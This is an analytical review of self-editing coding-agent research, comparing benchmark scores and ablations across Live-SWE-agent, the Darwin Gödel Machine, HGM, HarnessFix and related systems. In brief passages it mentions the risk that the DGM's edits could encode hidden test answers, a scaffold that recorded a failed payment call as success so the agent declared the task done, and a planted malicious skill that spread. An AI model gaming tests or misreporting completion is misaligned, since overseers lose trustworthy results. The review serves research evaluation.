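| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 | $0.28 / $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 | $0.56 / $0.68 |
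| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 | $0.46 / $0.48 |

The gains are 16 to 24 more issues solved out of 500. A single score has a standard error of about 2 points, so no single row is conclusive, but four gains in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. Cost changed little except with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it rose by about a fifth. With GPT-5 it fell by a cent, which Xia and colleagues attribute to one call to a custom tool replacing several shell commands.

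Xia and colleagues reused existing baseline results wherever they could, so the two columns may come from runs at different times and with slightly different versions of mini-SWE-agent. Such differences could account for some of a 3-point gap.

On SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 45.8% of tasks at $0.73 per issue. SWE-agent, which has close to 7,000 lines of code, had resolved 43.6% with the same model. The difference is about 16 tasks, only slightly more than the standard error of either score, so it is safer to conclude that the smaller Live-SWE-agent matched SWE-agent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Live-SWE-agent writing its own tools, because the two agents differ in many other ways.

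Later that month Xia and colleagues added a score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.5, which they described as very close to the score of Anthropic's hand-built scaffold. This result was still the latest entry in the project's news list in July 2026. Stronger models have since replaced all of these.

### Which change to the prompt mattered?

To separate the effects of the two additions, Xia and colleagues ran three versions of the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks.

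| Version | Issues resolved | Tools per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No tool instructions (mini-SWE-agent) | 62% | 0 |
| Instructions in the opening prompt only | 64% | 2.92 |
| Instructions and reflection message | 76% | 3.28 |

With only the opening instructions, the agent wrote nearly three tools per issue and solved one more of the 50 issues than it did without them. After the reflection message was added, it wrote about one more tool for every three issues and solved six more issues. If writing tools were enough to help, most of the gain should have come with the opening instructions alone.

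Xia and colleagues attribute the improvement to the message reminding the agent to design tools for the particular issue, which makes the tools better as well as slightly more numerous. The message could also help even if the model never writes a script, because it makes the model stop after each command and review what it has done, which could catch a wrong turn. A fourth version, with a message that asks the model to reflect but does not mention tools, would separate these explanations. With only 50 tasks and one run of each version, some of the 12-point jump may also be chance.

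### Which models benefit?

Xia and colleagues also compared the two agents on the same 50 tasks with six models.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Change in issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 44% | 14% | −15 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 60% | 58% | −1 |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 68% | +4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 50% | +2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 64% | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 76% | +7 |

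GPT-5-Nano's drop is the largest effect in the table and too big to be noise. Xia and colleagues read its logs and found that it did not understand why it should create tools and often got stuck in a loop. The prompt asks the model to make tools as well as fix the bug, and this model could not do both. The result also complicates their proposal to use Live-SWE-agent as a common scaffold for ranking models. They see it as an advantage that such a ranking would test toolmaking as well as bug fixing, but the 14% would badly mislead a reader who only wanted to know how well GPT-5-Nano repairs code.

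Among the other models, Xia and colleagues see stronger models gaining more, and they expect this trend to continue. Results on the full benchmark give it little support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 14 points on the 50 tasks but only 4.8 on all 500, while GPT-5-Mini lost 2 points on the 50 and gained 3.2 on the 500. Gemini 3 Pro, the highest scorer of the four models on the full set, gained no more than GPT-5-Mini.

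With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 50-task subset but by only 4.8 on the full set, mostly because the baseline's score changed. Live-SWE-agent scored 76% on the subset and 75.4% on the full set, while mini-SWE-agent scored 62% and 70.6%. GPT-5 follows the same pattern, with Live-SWE-agent at 68% and 68.4% and mini-SWE-agent at 60% and 65%. The plain agent happened to do badly on the 50 tasks, which made the tools look more useful than they were. The 4.8-point gain is the better estimate. The 12-point effect of the reflection message was measured on the same unrepresentative subset.

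### Retests with 2026 models

Two groups have since used Live-SWE-agent as a baseline for their own systems, and neither found that it beat mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Each group wanted its system to beat both agents, so it had no obvious reason to favour either.

*SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports the larger test, which covers five newer models, the 436 bug-fix tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 107 Python bug fixes from SWE-bench Pro.

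| Model | Verified: mini | Verified: Live | Pro: mini | Pro: Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 72.5% | 55.1% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.4% | 67.4% | 44.9% | 40.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6% | 74.3% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2% | 72.2% | 57.9% | 52.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 75.5% | 72.7% | 48.6% | 55.1% |
| Average | 73.7% | 71.8% | 50.5% | 51.4% |

On Verified, Live-SWE-agent scored higher than mini-SWE-agent with one model, the same with one and lower with three. On Pro, it led by an average of 0.9 points, or one task out of 107, but its results with individual models ranged from 5.6 points behind to 6.5 ahead. This test left 64 feature requests out of Verified, but they can hardly explain the change since 2025. For them to account for the whole original gain, Live-SWE-agent would have had to solve 16 to 24 more of them than mini-SWE-agent did.

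In five runs on 50 Pro issues with GPT-5.4-mini, Live-SWE-agent averaged 45.2% and mini-SWE-agent 42.4%. The standard deviations between runs were 3.4 and 2.2 points, so Live-SWE-agent may have a small advantage, but either agent could easily come first in a single run. *SWE-Doctor* reports one run for its ablation study, also on 50 Pro issues with this model, in which mini-SWE-agent led 44% to 40%.

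*AgentSPEX* (2026), which introduces a language for specifying an agent's steps, reports that Live-SWE-agent averaged 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while mini-SWE-agent averaged 76.2%. Xia and colleagues had reported 79.2% for Live-SWE-agent with Opus 4.5, though the settings may have differed.

These results go against the prediction that stronger models would benefit more. Newer models may already write a helper script when they need one, in which case the instruction to write an editor for every issue only adds work. Or the 2025 gains may have come partly from differences between the baseline runs and the new ones. Rerunning the old models with both agents side by side would help decide between these explanations.

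Mini-SWE-agent left room for improvement on the Pro tasks. SWE-Doctor's own system writes tests that reproduce the bug, runs them in a debugger, and passes the diagnosis to an unmodified mini-SWE-agent. It averaged 59.4%, 8.9 points above mini-SWE-agent alone, at $0.64 per issue against $0.52. Live-SWE-agent could in principle have written such debugging tools for itself, but its scores on the same tasks barely differed from mini-SWE-agent's. It did cost less, at $0.40 per issue.

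## Do gains add up when an agent keeps its edits from one task to the next?

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each issue, so it has no improvement curve. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later issues. The share of issues that the agent would resolve with the scaffold it has after n issues, p(Σₙ), could then rise, level off or fall as n grows.

Saved tools might cut costs more than they raise scores. A saved file editor would spare Live-SWE-agent from writing a new one for each issue, but the agent would have an editor either way. A saved tool raises the score only if the agent would have built it badly, or not at all, for the current issue.

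An agent that saves its tools as it works forms a single lineage under the latest-only rule. SICA can go back to an earlier version because it reruns its benchmarks after every edit, but an agent working on live issues usually has no hidden tests to show whether a patch was right, let alone whether a tool helped. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), in which a frozen model rewrote its own scaffold for text games, identifies two limits on such editing, the model's ability and how informative the feedback is. Zhou and colleagues describe TTHE, a system that edits its scaffold during testing without seeing the answers, so it has to judge each edit by indirect signs in the logs of its own runs.

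### How saved edits can lower the score

An agent that kept every tool it made would have about 1,640 scripts after 500 issues, at the average of 3.28 tools per issue that Xia and colleagues measured. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested how a fixed model performs as its options increase. The study added tools in stages, the most widely used first, up to 520 in all, and retested the agent on tasks from earlier stages. Performance fell by 12.1%, even though every tool those tasks needed was still available. It fell by 13.8% when the additions were skills (written procedures) and by 46.4% when they were specialist agents that a lead agent had to choose among and direct.

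Those tasks were mostly office and computer work, and the benchmark supplied the tools. Tools the agent wrote itself might be harder to use, because dozens of near-identical editors are difficult to tell apart. They might also be easier to use if the agent loaded only a few at a time.

Tools can also be too specific to one repository. The MARC analyser that Live-SWE-agent wrote for Open Library would be useless for an issue in Django. Written lessons have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues cite CTIM-Rover, which gave an existing repair agent general and repository-specific memories from earlier tasks. CTIM-Rover did no better than the original agent, and its developers thought irrelevant memories had probably distracted the model.

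Some tools may hinder the agent from the start. Across the five models and two benchmarks in *SWE-Doctor*, Live-SWE-agent was the only one of the three agents to solve 38 issues, while plain mini-SWE-agent was the only one to solve 51. Luck accounts for some of both counts. But an agent that saved every tool would carry the unhelpful ones into later issues.

Deleting a bad tool may not undo the harm. In work that Zhou and colleagues review, defective skills influenced the skills that an agent wrote afterwards, so removing the originals did not remove the faults. In another experiment, a planted malicious skill spread in the same way because the agent used it as a template.

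To decide what to delete, Zhou and colleagues define the contribution of a saved item k to a collection K as

γ(k) = G(K) − G(K without k)

where G is the agent's expected score with that collection. A small or negative γ marks k as a candidate for removal. The answer depends on what else is in the collection. If K contains two copies of one editor, deleting either copy changes nothing, so both have a γ of zero even though the agent needs one of them. Measuring γ is also expensive, since it takes a set of runs with the item and another without it. On 50 issues, the effect of one script would usually disappear in the noise.

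### Admitting only the repairs that pass a test

Many systems keep information between tasks without editing the agent's program. SWE-Exp, for example, stores lessons from past repairs and retrieves them for new issues. Others change the model as well. In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) retrained a small model on tasks aimed at its weaknesses. After three rounds, it reached 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8 points above its starting score.

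Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, leave the model alone and edit prompts, tools and control code. Their system, HarnessFix, works on batches of finished tasks:

1. The coding agent attempts a set of training tasks. A trace agent breaks each log into steps and links them to the prompts or lines of code that produced them.
2. A diagnosis agent follows each failure back to the step responsible, then merges failures with the same cause into one record.
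3. A repair agent chooses from a fixed list of repair types, which Chen and colleagues drew from the development history of 30 open-source agents. It specifies which files the patch may touch and writes the patch.
4. A validation agent checks that the patch stays within those limits and tests it on separate tasks. The patch enters the scaffold only if it reduces the fault and breaks few of the tasks that the agent used to solve.

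In one failure, the agent requested a payment through an app but left out the receiver's email address, which the app's documentation listed as required. The scaffold hid the resulting error and recorded the step as a success, and its completion check then let the agent declare the task finished. The repair specification required the scaffold to show such errors to the model and to require evidence of a real payment request before finishing. A saved note about the email field would have helped only with that app, whereas this repair covers any call that fails silently.

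HarnessFix also records every patch it tries, including rejected ones, with the reason for rejection and the conditions under which the repair applies. This helps it avoid proposing the same failed change again. Most bad changes never enter the scaffold, so the system has less need to find and delete them.

For the SWE-bench test, Chen and colleagues started from mini-SWE-agent and took 250 issues from the Verified set. They used 100 for diagnosis, 50 for validation and 100 for the final score. With GPT-5 mini the resolve rate rose from 45.3% to 57.3%, averaged over three runs. Four other models gained between 8.4 and 10.6 points. Removing parts of the system gave these results with GPT-5 mini:

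| Version | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Unrepaired mini-SWE-agent | 45.3% |
| Repairs to prompts only | 48.3% |
| Free-form edits in place of the listed repair types | 49.3% |
| No diagnosis of the failed runs | 50.7% |
| No validation gate | 53.3% |
| Full HarnessFix | 57.3% |

The gate accounts for 4 of the 12 points. Free-form editing, which is closer to what SICA does, kept only a third of the gain. The order of the middle rows is uncertain because they differ by only one or two points, and each point is one issue out of 100.

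The starting scores are oddly low. In the comparison by Xia and colleagues, Mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5-Mini resolved 59.8% of all 500 issues, more than the repaired agent resolved here. The baselines for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are also 9 to 14 points below their scores on the full set. The 100 test issues may be harder than average, or the agent may have run under tighter limits. If the limits were tighter, some repairs may only have fixed problems specific to that setup.

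Some repairs also suited one model better than others. On GAIA, a set of research questions, a scaffold repaired for GPT-5 mini raised four other models' scores by 5.5 to 9.5 points, while scaffolds repaired for each of those models raised their scores by 14.5 to 17.7 points.

HarnessFix reports scores only before and after patching, not after each accepted patch. Chen and colleagues divided the issues at random, so the tasks have no order in which to track gains.

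### Scores along a stream of tasks

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Auto-Harness*, did track scores over successive tasks, though none was a software repair. Their agents worked through prediction markets, computer-security challenges and event forecasts in date order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the tasks while Claude Opus 4.6 edited the scaffold between batches.

The system stores prompts, skills and tools in branches of a git repository. The editing agents keep notes on recurring failures, the explanations they have tested and the results. In each cycle they rank the failures, research the causes, build changes and check them with whatever tests are available. They are meant to learn a task's outcome only after it is settled, for example when a market has closed. Old versions stay in git, and the system can send a task to a different branch, but a harmful change that passes the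 checks can stay in use until a later cycle revises it.

Liu and colleagues ran an unedited Sonnet on the same tasks and measured how far each evolving agent was ahead of it. This lead is a better measure than the raw score, which can rise just because the tasks get easier. On the security challenges, their full system solved 50.2% and the unedited Sonnet solved 37.2%. The full system stayed ahead in every stage of the security and market streams.

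They also adapted five earlier methods, with less regular results. A-Evolve is a single-lineage method that edits one version after another. On the security challenges, it began 2.5 points behind the unedited agent and ended 23 points ahead. On the markets, a version of SkillOS, which collects skills, fell from 19.6 points ahead to 20.7 points behind as its instructions doubled in volume and the share of markets it answered dropped from 47.2% to 3.5%. Stored instructions grew in all 16 runs that Liu and colleagues examined, and four of those runs did worse overall than no editing.

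A market that the agent declines to trade counts as wrong in the market scores, so the last column below shows correct trades divided by trades made.

| Agent | Markets traded | Correct, of all markets | Correct, of those traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Sonnet | 31.5% | 22.2% | 70% |
| A-Evolve | 21.1% | 18.4% | 87% |
| SkillOS | 24.1% | 21.4% | 89% |
| Full system | 97.9% | 80.9% | 83% |
| Rule that follows the market's favourite | 100% | 72.0% | 72% |

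Most of the jump from 22.2% to 80.9% comes from trading nearly every market, so the 8.9-point lead over a rule that needs no model is a fairer measure of the edits. A-Evolve and SkillOS became more selective, which made them right more often when they traded but lowered their totals. This selectiveness can reinforce itself, because an agent that skips most markets has few trades to learn from. Zhou and colleagues point out that a saved rule changes which situations an agent meets later, and so which failures can inform the next edit.

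Liu and colleagues found signs that the gains level off. The largest gains, 59.1 points on average, came from tasks on which only the edited agent committed to an answer. The share of such tasks peaked early and ended at 16.4%, while the share on which only the unedited agent made a proper attempt rose from 8.7% to 11.4%.

Stopping the edits did not preserve the gains either. Liu and colleagues froze a scaffold partway through and reran the later tasks with it. The frozen scaffold fell further behind the version that was still being edited as the new tasks became less similar to the earlier ones (correlation −0.53). A flat performance curve on a changing stream of tasks can therefore mean that the edits are only keeping up with changes in the tasks. A coding agent that moved from one project to another might show the same pattern, with saved tools helping until the project changed.

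Liu and colleagues recorded one history per method and did not equalise the amount of computing used for editing. They treat the forecasting results as exploratory because some answers leaked to the agents early, and they could not rule out leaks in the market data.

### A curve on SWE-bench Verified that slows down

*Synergy* (2026) presents a general-purpose agent and reports its SWE-bench Verified score for each epoch as it accumulates experience. The score rose from 63.0% to 82.6% with Qwen3.5 397B and from 60.8% to 83.0% with Nex 1.1. More than 70% of each gain had arrived by epoch 5, when both scores were above 76%, and both kept rising more slowly after that. The agent produced a patch for about 95% of issues throughout, so the improvement came from better patches rather than more of them.

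An epoch usually means one pass through a whole set of tasks. If Synergy's epochs repeat the same issues, the later scores measure practice on familiar problems, and the slowdown may only mean that few unsolved issues remained. The curve also reflects all accumulated experience, so it doesn't isolate the effect of edits to tools or control code.

None of these results shows how the resolve rate of an agent that edits its own tools changes as it sees more new software issues. Live-SWE-agent could test this by working through the 500 Verified issues in random order, once keeping its tools between issues and once discarding them after each issue. At the $0.68 per issue that Xia and colleagues reported with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single pass would cost $340. Three passes of each kind, in different orders, would cost about $2,000, less than a tenth of the cost of the DGM's run. The passes with saved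 tools would be slow because the agent would have to finish each issue before starting the next.

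## How do archive-based systems work, and what did the archive add?

The best-known archive-based system is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025, with a revised paper in March 2026. They also tested versions with parts removed, so their paper is the main early evidence on how much an archive helps.

### One iteration of the DGM

The archive starts with a single agent. Each of the 80 iterations then tries to add one new version:

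1. A sampling rule draws a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 receives the parent's source code and the record of a task that the parent failed. The record contains the issue, the agent's log, its patch, the benchmark's hidden tests and the test results. The model proposes one improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolves that issue in its own code. The result is the child.
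4. The child goes through the staged tests. The DGM discards it if the first 10 tasks show that it can no longer edit code, and otherwise adds it to the archive. Only a child that resolves over 40% of the first 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two goes on to the last 140.

The agent may rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow, but it cannot change the archive or the rule that picks parents.

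Because o1 is given the hidden tests, an edit could write the answers into the agent. The prompt asks for an improvement that is not specific to any one issue or repository. Zhang and colleagues also read the logs and edits and found no sign of memorised test cases. The agent has no access to the tests while it works on a task.

### How the DGM picks a parent

The sampling rule gives each version a weight. For a version with score α (between 0 and 1) and n children that can still edit code,

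s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

w = s × h

The first formula converts a version's score into a number that rises steeply when the score is around 50%. The second lowers the weight of a version that already has working children. A version's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose the archive holds only two agents. Agent A resolves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, while agent B resolves 30% and has none.

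| Agent | Score | Working children | s | h | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 46% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.119 | 54% |

B is more likely to be chosen as the parent, although it scores 20 points lower than A. Before either agent had children, A had an 81% chance of being chosen. The best-so-far rule would choose A every time, however many children it already had.

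Even an untried version at the starting score of 20% has a weight of 0.047, about the same as a 50% version with ten working children. However, broken children do not count towards n, so a parent whose edits keep failing keeps the same weight and can continue to use up iterations.

### The 80-iteration run

The resolve rate on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best one, comparable to the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. In a separate run on Polyglot, where the agents used o3-mini to solve tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same two agents on all 225 Polyglot tasks, the scores were 14.2% and 30.7%. The gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5, as one would expect after picking the top scorer from many versions on a small set of tasks.

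Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but descendants of each later outscored every earlier agent. The best-so-far rule would have prevented building on either ancestor.

This is the paper's strongest evidence that weak versions can be useful stepping stones, but it has two possible readings. The edit may really have made the agent worse until a later edit made use of it. Or the child may have been as good as its parent but scored lower by chance on its test tasks, in which case the archive helped by keeping a version whose score was too low. A single lineage could get the second benefit, but not the first, by testing each version more thoroughly.

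Many later versions descend from one ancestor, number 24. Besides the finer-grained file editor, the final agent gained the ability to make several attempts at a task, use what earlier attempts had produced, and have another model choose the best result. SICA made no change of this kind in its main run. The archive may not be the reason for this difference, because SICA's utility penalized spending money and time, and repeated attempts use more of both. The DGM selected on the benchmark score alone, and Zhang and colleagues report that its better agents cost more to run than the starting agent.

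The changes helped outside SWE-bench too. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never attempted, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. The SWE-bench agent also kept its lead over the starting agent when it ran on other models.

### Removing one part at a time

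Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The last column refers to the SWE-bench runs.

| Run | Next parent | Who makes the edit | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks | New versions that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Any stored version | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| DGM Greedy | Best so far | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |
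| Fixed improver | Any stored version | Always the starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Latest-only | Newest working version | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The two single lineages in this table both started at 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot. The latest-only run gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. The best-so-far run gained about 20 points and 16 points, roughly two-thirds of what the full DGM gained on each benchmark. On SWE-bench, the full DGM finished 27 points above the latest-only run. Comparing scores before choosing a parent closed 16.7 points of that gap, even with a single lineage. If the figures are reliable, the archive contributed the remaining 10.3 points.

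The fixed-improver version isolates the effect of self-editing. It kept the archive, but the starting agent made every edit, as in ADAS. Its score improved early and then flattened. Removing self-editing lowered the score about as much as removing the ability to choose older parents.

### Why the latest-only run barely moved

Under the latest-only rule, a version damaged by an edit still becomes the next parent if it can edit code. Its children inherit the fault, and the agent writing the next edit is less capable. Zhang and colleagues explain this briefly, saying that a poor self-modification makes later improvements harder.

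The share of working versions does not show that the latest-only run damaged its agents' ability to edit. In 80 iterations, that run produced 26 working versions (32.5%), while the full DGM produced 41 (51.3%). But the run with a fixed improver also produced 32.5%, and its editor was the untouched starting agent throughout. By this measure, the agents in the latest-only run were no better or worse at producing working versions than the agent they began with.

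The most likely explanation for the 16-point gap between those two runs is therefore the code they built on. The fixed improver could skip a bad version and edit a better one, while the latest-only run built on each working edit even if it had lowered the score. The inherited fault probably mattered more than the weakened editor, but the runs differ in both their editor and their choice of parents, so comparing them can't settle the point.

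Zhang and colleagues estimate that the full DGM run also cost more, at $22,000 compared with about $10,000 each for the fixed-improver and latest-only runs. Testing of a broken child stops after 10 tasks, so a run with fewer working versions spends less on tests. The three runs therefore made similar numbers of edit attempts, but the full DGM run produced more test data on the results.

### Does DGM Greedy stand in for SICA?

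Zhang and colleagues write that their best-so-far run replicates SICA's approach in the DGM's setting. It replicates the choice of parent. Most of the rest is different:

- DGM Greedy starts from the DGM's simple agent with two tools, whereas SICA starts with sub-agents and an overseer.
- It ranks versions by benchmark score alone, without SICA's allowance for cost and speed.
- Its edits come from o1's diagnosis of a failed task, whereas SICA's agent looks through the results of all earlier versions for an idea.

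SICA's own run also used different tasks and a five-minute limit. The 39.7% score comes from one selection rule tested inside the DGM, not from SICA.

The number of runs behind the 39.7% figure is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They give no spread for DGM Greedy or for any SWE-bench runs. No single test on 60 or 200 tasks can produce 39.7%, because the nearest scores are 38.3% and 40.0% on 60 tasks, and 39.5% and 40.0% on 200. An average of three 200-task scores could come to 39.7%, but the paper does not describe one.

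The other three SWE-bench scores are consistent with a 200-task test, with 100, 78 and 46 tasks resolved. If DGM Greedy's score also comes from 200 tasks, its deficit is about 20 tasks, or roughly twice the standard error of the difference, so bad luck on the test tasks probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Bad luck in the search remains possible, since another run of the same rule would start with different ideas and might end several points higher or lower.

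A best-so-far lineage can also stall because one version got a lucky score, even if that version isn't a local optimum. For example, a version with a true resolve rate of 35% might happen to resolve 26 of 60 tasks, or 43%. A child with a true rate of 40% then has only about a one-in-four chance of beating that score. If it doesn't, the system goes back to editing the lucky parent. Retesting the parent would expose the mistake, but neither SICA nor the DGM routinely retests old versions, though a later archive-based system does.

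### Judging a version by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues presented the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) at the ICLR conference in 2026. They argue that a version's own score is a poor guide to its value as a parent, because a strong agent may have weak descendants while a mediocre one may start a line that keeps improving. HGM therefore scores an ancestor together with all its descendants, a group that the biologist Julian Huxley called a "clade".

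The estimate for a version is the share of successful attempts in its whole clade:

solved attempts in the clade / all attempts in the clade

Suppose version X solved 12 of 20 tasks and its children together solved 15 of 60, while version Y solved 8 of 20 and its children solved 30 of 60. X itself scored higher, 60% against 40%. But counting the children, X's clade solved 27 of 80 attempts (34%) and Y's solved 38 of 80 (48%), so HGM will usually edit Y.

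HGM's Thompson sampling draws a success rate for each version from a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each rate is given the clade's record. Y would draw a higher rate than X about 96% of the time. HGM also multiplies the counts by the total budget divided by the budget left, which narrows the curves as the run goes on. With half the budget spent, Y would draw the higher rate more than 99% of the time. The search therefore gives weak-looking versions most of their chances early.

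HGM also changes when testing happens. SICA and the DGM run a batch of tests on each new version as soon as it is created. HGM runs one task at a time and decides after each whether to test an existing version again or create a new one. It creates a new version only when N^0.6 is at least the number of versions so far, where N is the number of attempts made. After 800 attempts, this rule allows about 55 versions, which average under 15 attempts each. Promising versions get many more than the average, and a version that fails its first nine tasks gets few.

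At the end, HGM has to choose among versions that were tested on very different numbers of tasks. It picks the one with the highest pessimistic estimate, which is the success rate that the version's true success rate exceeds with 99% probability. A version that solved 3 of 3 tasks has a pessimistic estimate of 32%, and one that solved 34 of 60 has about 42%, so HGM would pick the second.

Wang and colleagues tested their premise on finished runs by comparing the rating each system had given a version with the best score any of its descendants reached. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA's ratings, 0.29 for the DGM's, and 0.78 for HGM's clade estimates. To avoid circular reasoning, they excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the clade estimate.

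These correlations weight each version by its number of attempts. Without the weights, HGM's figure drops to 0.51, not far above the 0.41 and 0.44 of the other two. On Polyglot the unweighted gap is wide, 0.87 against 0.36 and 0.27. Each figure also comes from a different run with its own family tree, so the trees may explain part of the difference. For single lineages, the weak correlation for plain scores matters most, because the best-so-far rule uses only those scores to pick a parent.

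The paper also proves that a search with exact knowledge of how well each version's descendants would do could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that every edit uses the same amount of resources, that finding proofs uses none, and that only the final agent's quality counts. HGM can only estimate how well descendants will do from past attempts, so the theorem explains the choice of measure but doesn't guarantee HGM's results.

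### Four systems on the same 60 tasks

Wang and colleagues ran SICA, the DGM and HGM under the same conditions, which the DGM paper had not done. All three began from the DGM's starting agent with small changes and had a budget of 800 task attempts. On the first 60 tasks of the DGM's SWE-bench set, GPT-5 made the edits and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, two sizes of the Qwen3-Coder model filled these two roles. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with 59 tasks rather than 60.

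| System | SWE-bench tasks resolved, of 60 | Polyglot tasks solved, of 59 | CPU-hours on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 24 | 12 | None |
| SICA | 30 | 15 | "Infinite loop" |
| DGM | 32 | 16 | 1,231 |
| HGM | 34 | 18 | 517 |

The "infinite loop" entry appears in place of SICA's running time. After 360 attempts, 45% of its budget, SICA kept sending the model queries longer than its context window and stopped making progress. If each version attempted all 60 tasks, 360 attempts cover six versions, including the starting agent. SICA's result of 30 is therefore the best from about five edits in a run that broke down. On Polyglot, SICA finished its run without this problem.

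Each system solved two more SWE-bench tasks than the one ranked below it. The standard error of a single score on 60 tasks is about four tasks, so the order could easily be due to chance, though it was the same on Polyglot. The archive's advantage is also much smaller here than in the DGM's own ablation, where the full system led the best-so-far run by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Here, the DGM led SICA by 3.3 points on SWE-bench and 1.7 on Polyglot.

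Short runs may explain some of that. If every version took all 60 tasks, 800 attempts would cover only 13 versions, whereas the original DGM run made 80 and went through its second dip at iteration 56. If an archive needs dozens of versions before its side branches become useful, these runs were too short to show the benefit. But SICA came within two tasks of the DGM with less than half the budget. The comparison gives little evidence that single lineages have a lower ceiling, but it was too short to rule that out.

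Xia and colleagues tested Live-SWE-agent on the same 60 tasks and reported 39 resolved, five more than HGM, with no time spent on offline editing. They copied the other systems' scores from the earlier comparison, in which GPT-5 mini solved the tasks, rather than rerunning those systems. Their own default model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they used it here, the model could account for the whole lead, since plain mini-SWE-agent scored 10.8 points higher with Sonnet 4.5 than with GPT-5 mini on the full benchmark, equivalent to six or seven tasks out of 60. Live-SWE-agent also starts from a different agent, mini-SWE-agent, which has no available score on these 60 tasks, so it is unclear how much the toolmaking added.

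HGM's larger run allows a better comparison with Live-SWE-agent. Wang and colleagues gave HGM all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 8,000 attempts and a starting agent with only a shell. With GPT-5 mini, the resolve rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Xia and colleagues had listed mini-SWE-agent at 59.8% and Live-SWE-agent at 63.0% with the same model and benchmark. The tests were separate and had different time limits, but HGM's long archive search ended about level with two small agents that had undergone no search.

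Some of HGM's gain carried over to new tasks. On the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in the Verified set, the evolved agent resolved 83, the starting agent 72, and the hand-built SWE-agent 82, all with GPT-5 mini. The evolved agent's gain over the starting agent was 5.3 percentage points, compared with 8.2 on the tasks used for the search.

### Sharing findings between branches

In a tree of versions, unlike in a single line, improvements can end up on separate branches. If an agent on one branch builds a good search tool and an agent on another builds a good editor, no version has both unless some agent builds one of them again. Two systems from 2026 try to fix this by letting an agent learn from other branches when it edits itself.

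*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, GEA, that edits agents in pairs. It picks two parents that score well and solve different tasks from their nearest rivals. It then pools their past code changes with the log, patch and test result from a task that each one failed. Each parent reads the whole pool before editing its own code, and both children go into the archive if they work. In a rerun of the DGM's design, the best agent had five of nine useful tools, and the other four remained on branches that did not lead to it. GEA's best agent had eight and drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the DGM's.

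Weng and colleagues report 71.0% for GEA and 56.7% for the DGM on SWE-bench Verified, and 88.3% against 68.3% on Polyglot, with the same number of new agents in each. The two SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. The DGM's 56.7% is 34 of 60 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 60 gives 71.0%. That score does fit 355 of 500, and their procedure runs the top two agents on the full benchmark. The lower-ranked agents' scores all fit 60 tasks, so they are safer to compare. GEA's third-best agent resolved 38 tasks and the DGM's resolved 29, while the fifth-best agents resolved 35 and 27.

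The lead therefore looks real, but editing doesn't explain all of GEA's rise from 20.0% to 71.0%. Both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of their SWE-bench runs. On the full benchmark, unedited mini-SWE-agent scores 70.6% with Sonnet 4.5, almost the same as GEA's best agent.

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's search but changes what the agent reads before an edit. The agent can read one failed attempt, as in HGM; its own attempts at two tasks, which can reveal a recurring fault; or another branch's attempt at the task it failed. The archive already holds these logs, so comparing them requires no extra tests. The agent reads much less history than the full archive that hurt the meta agent in the experiments by El and colleagues.

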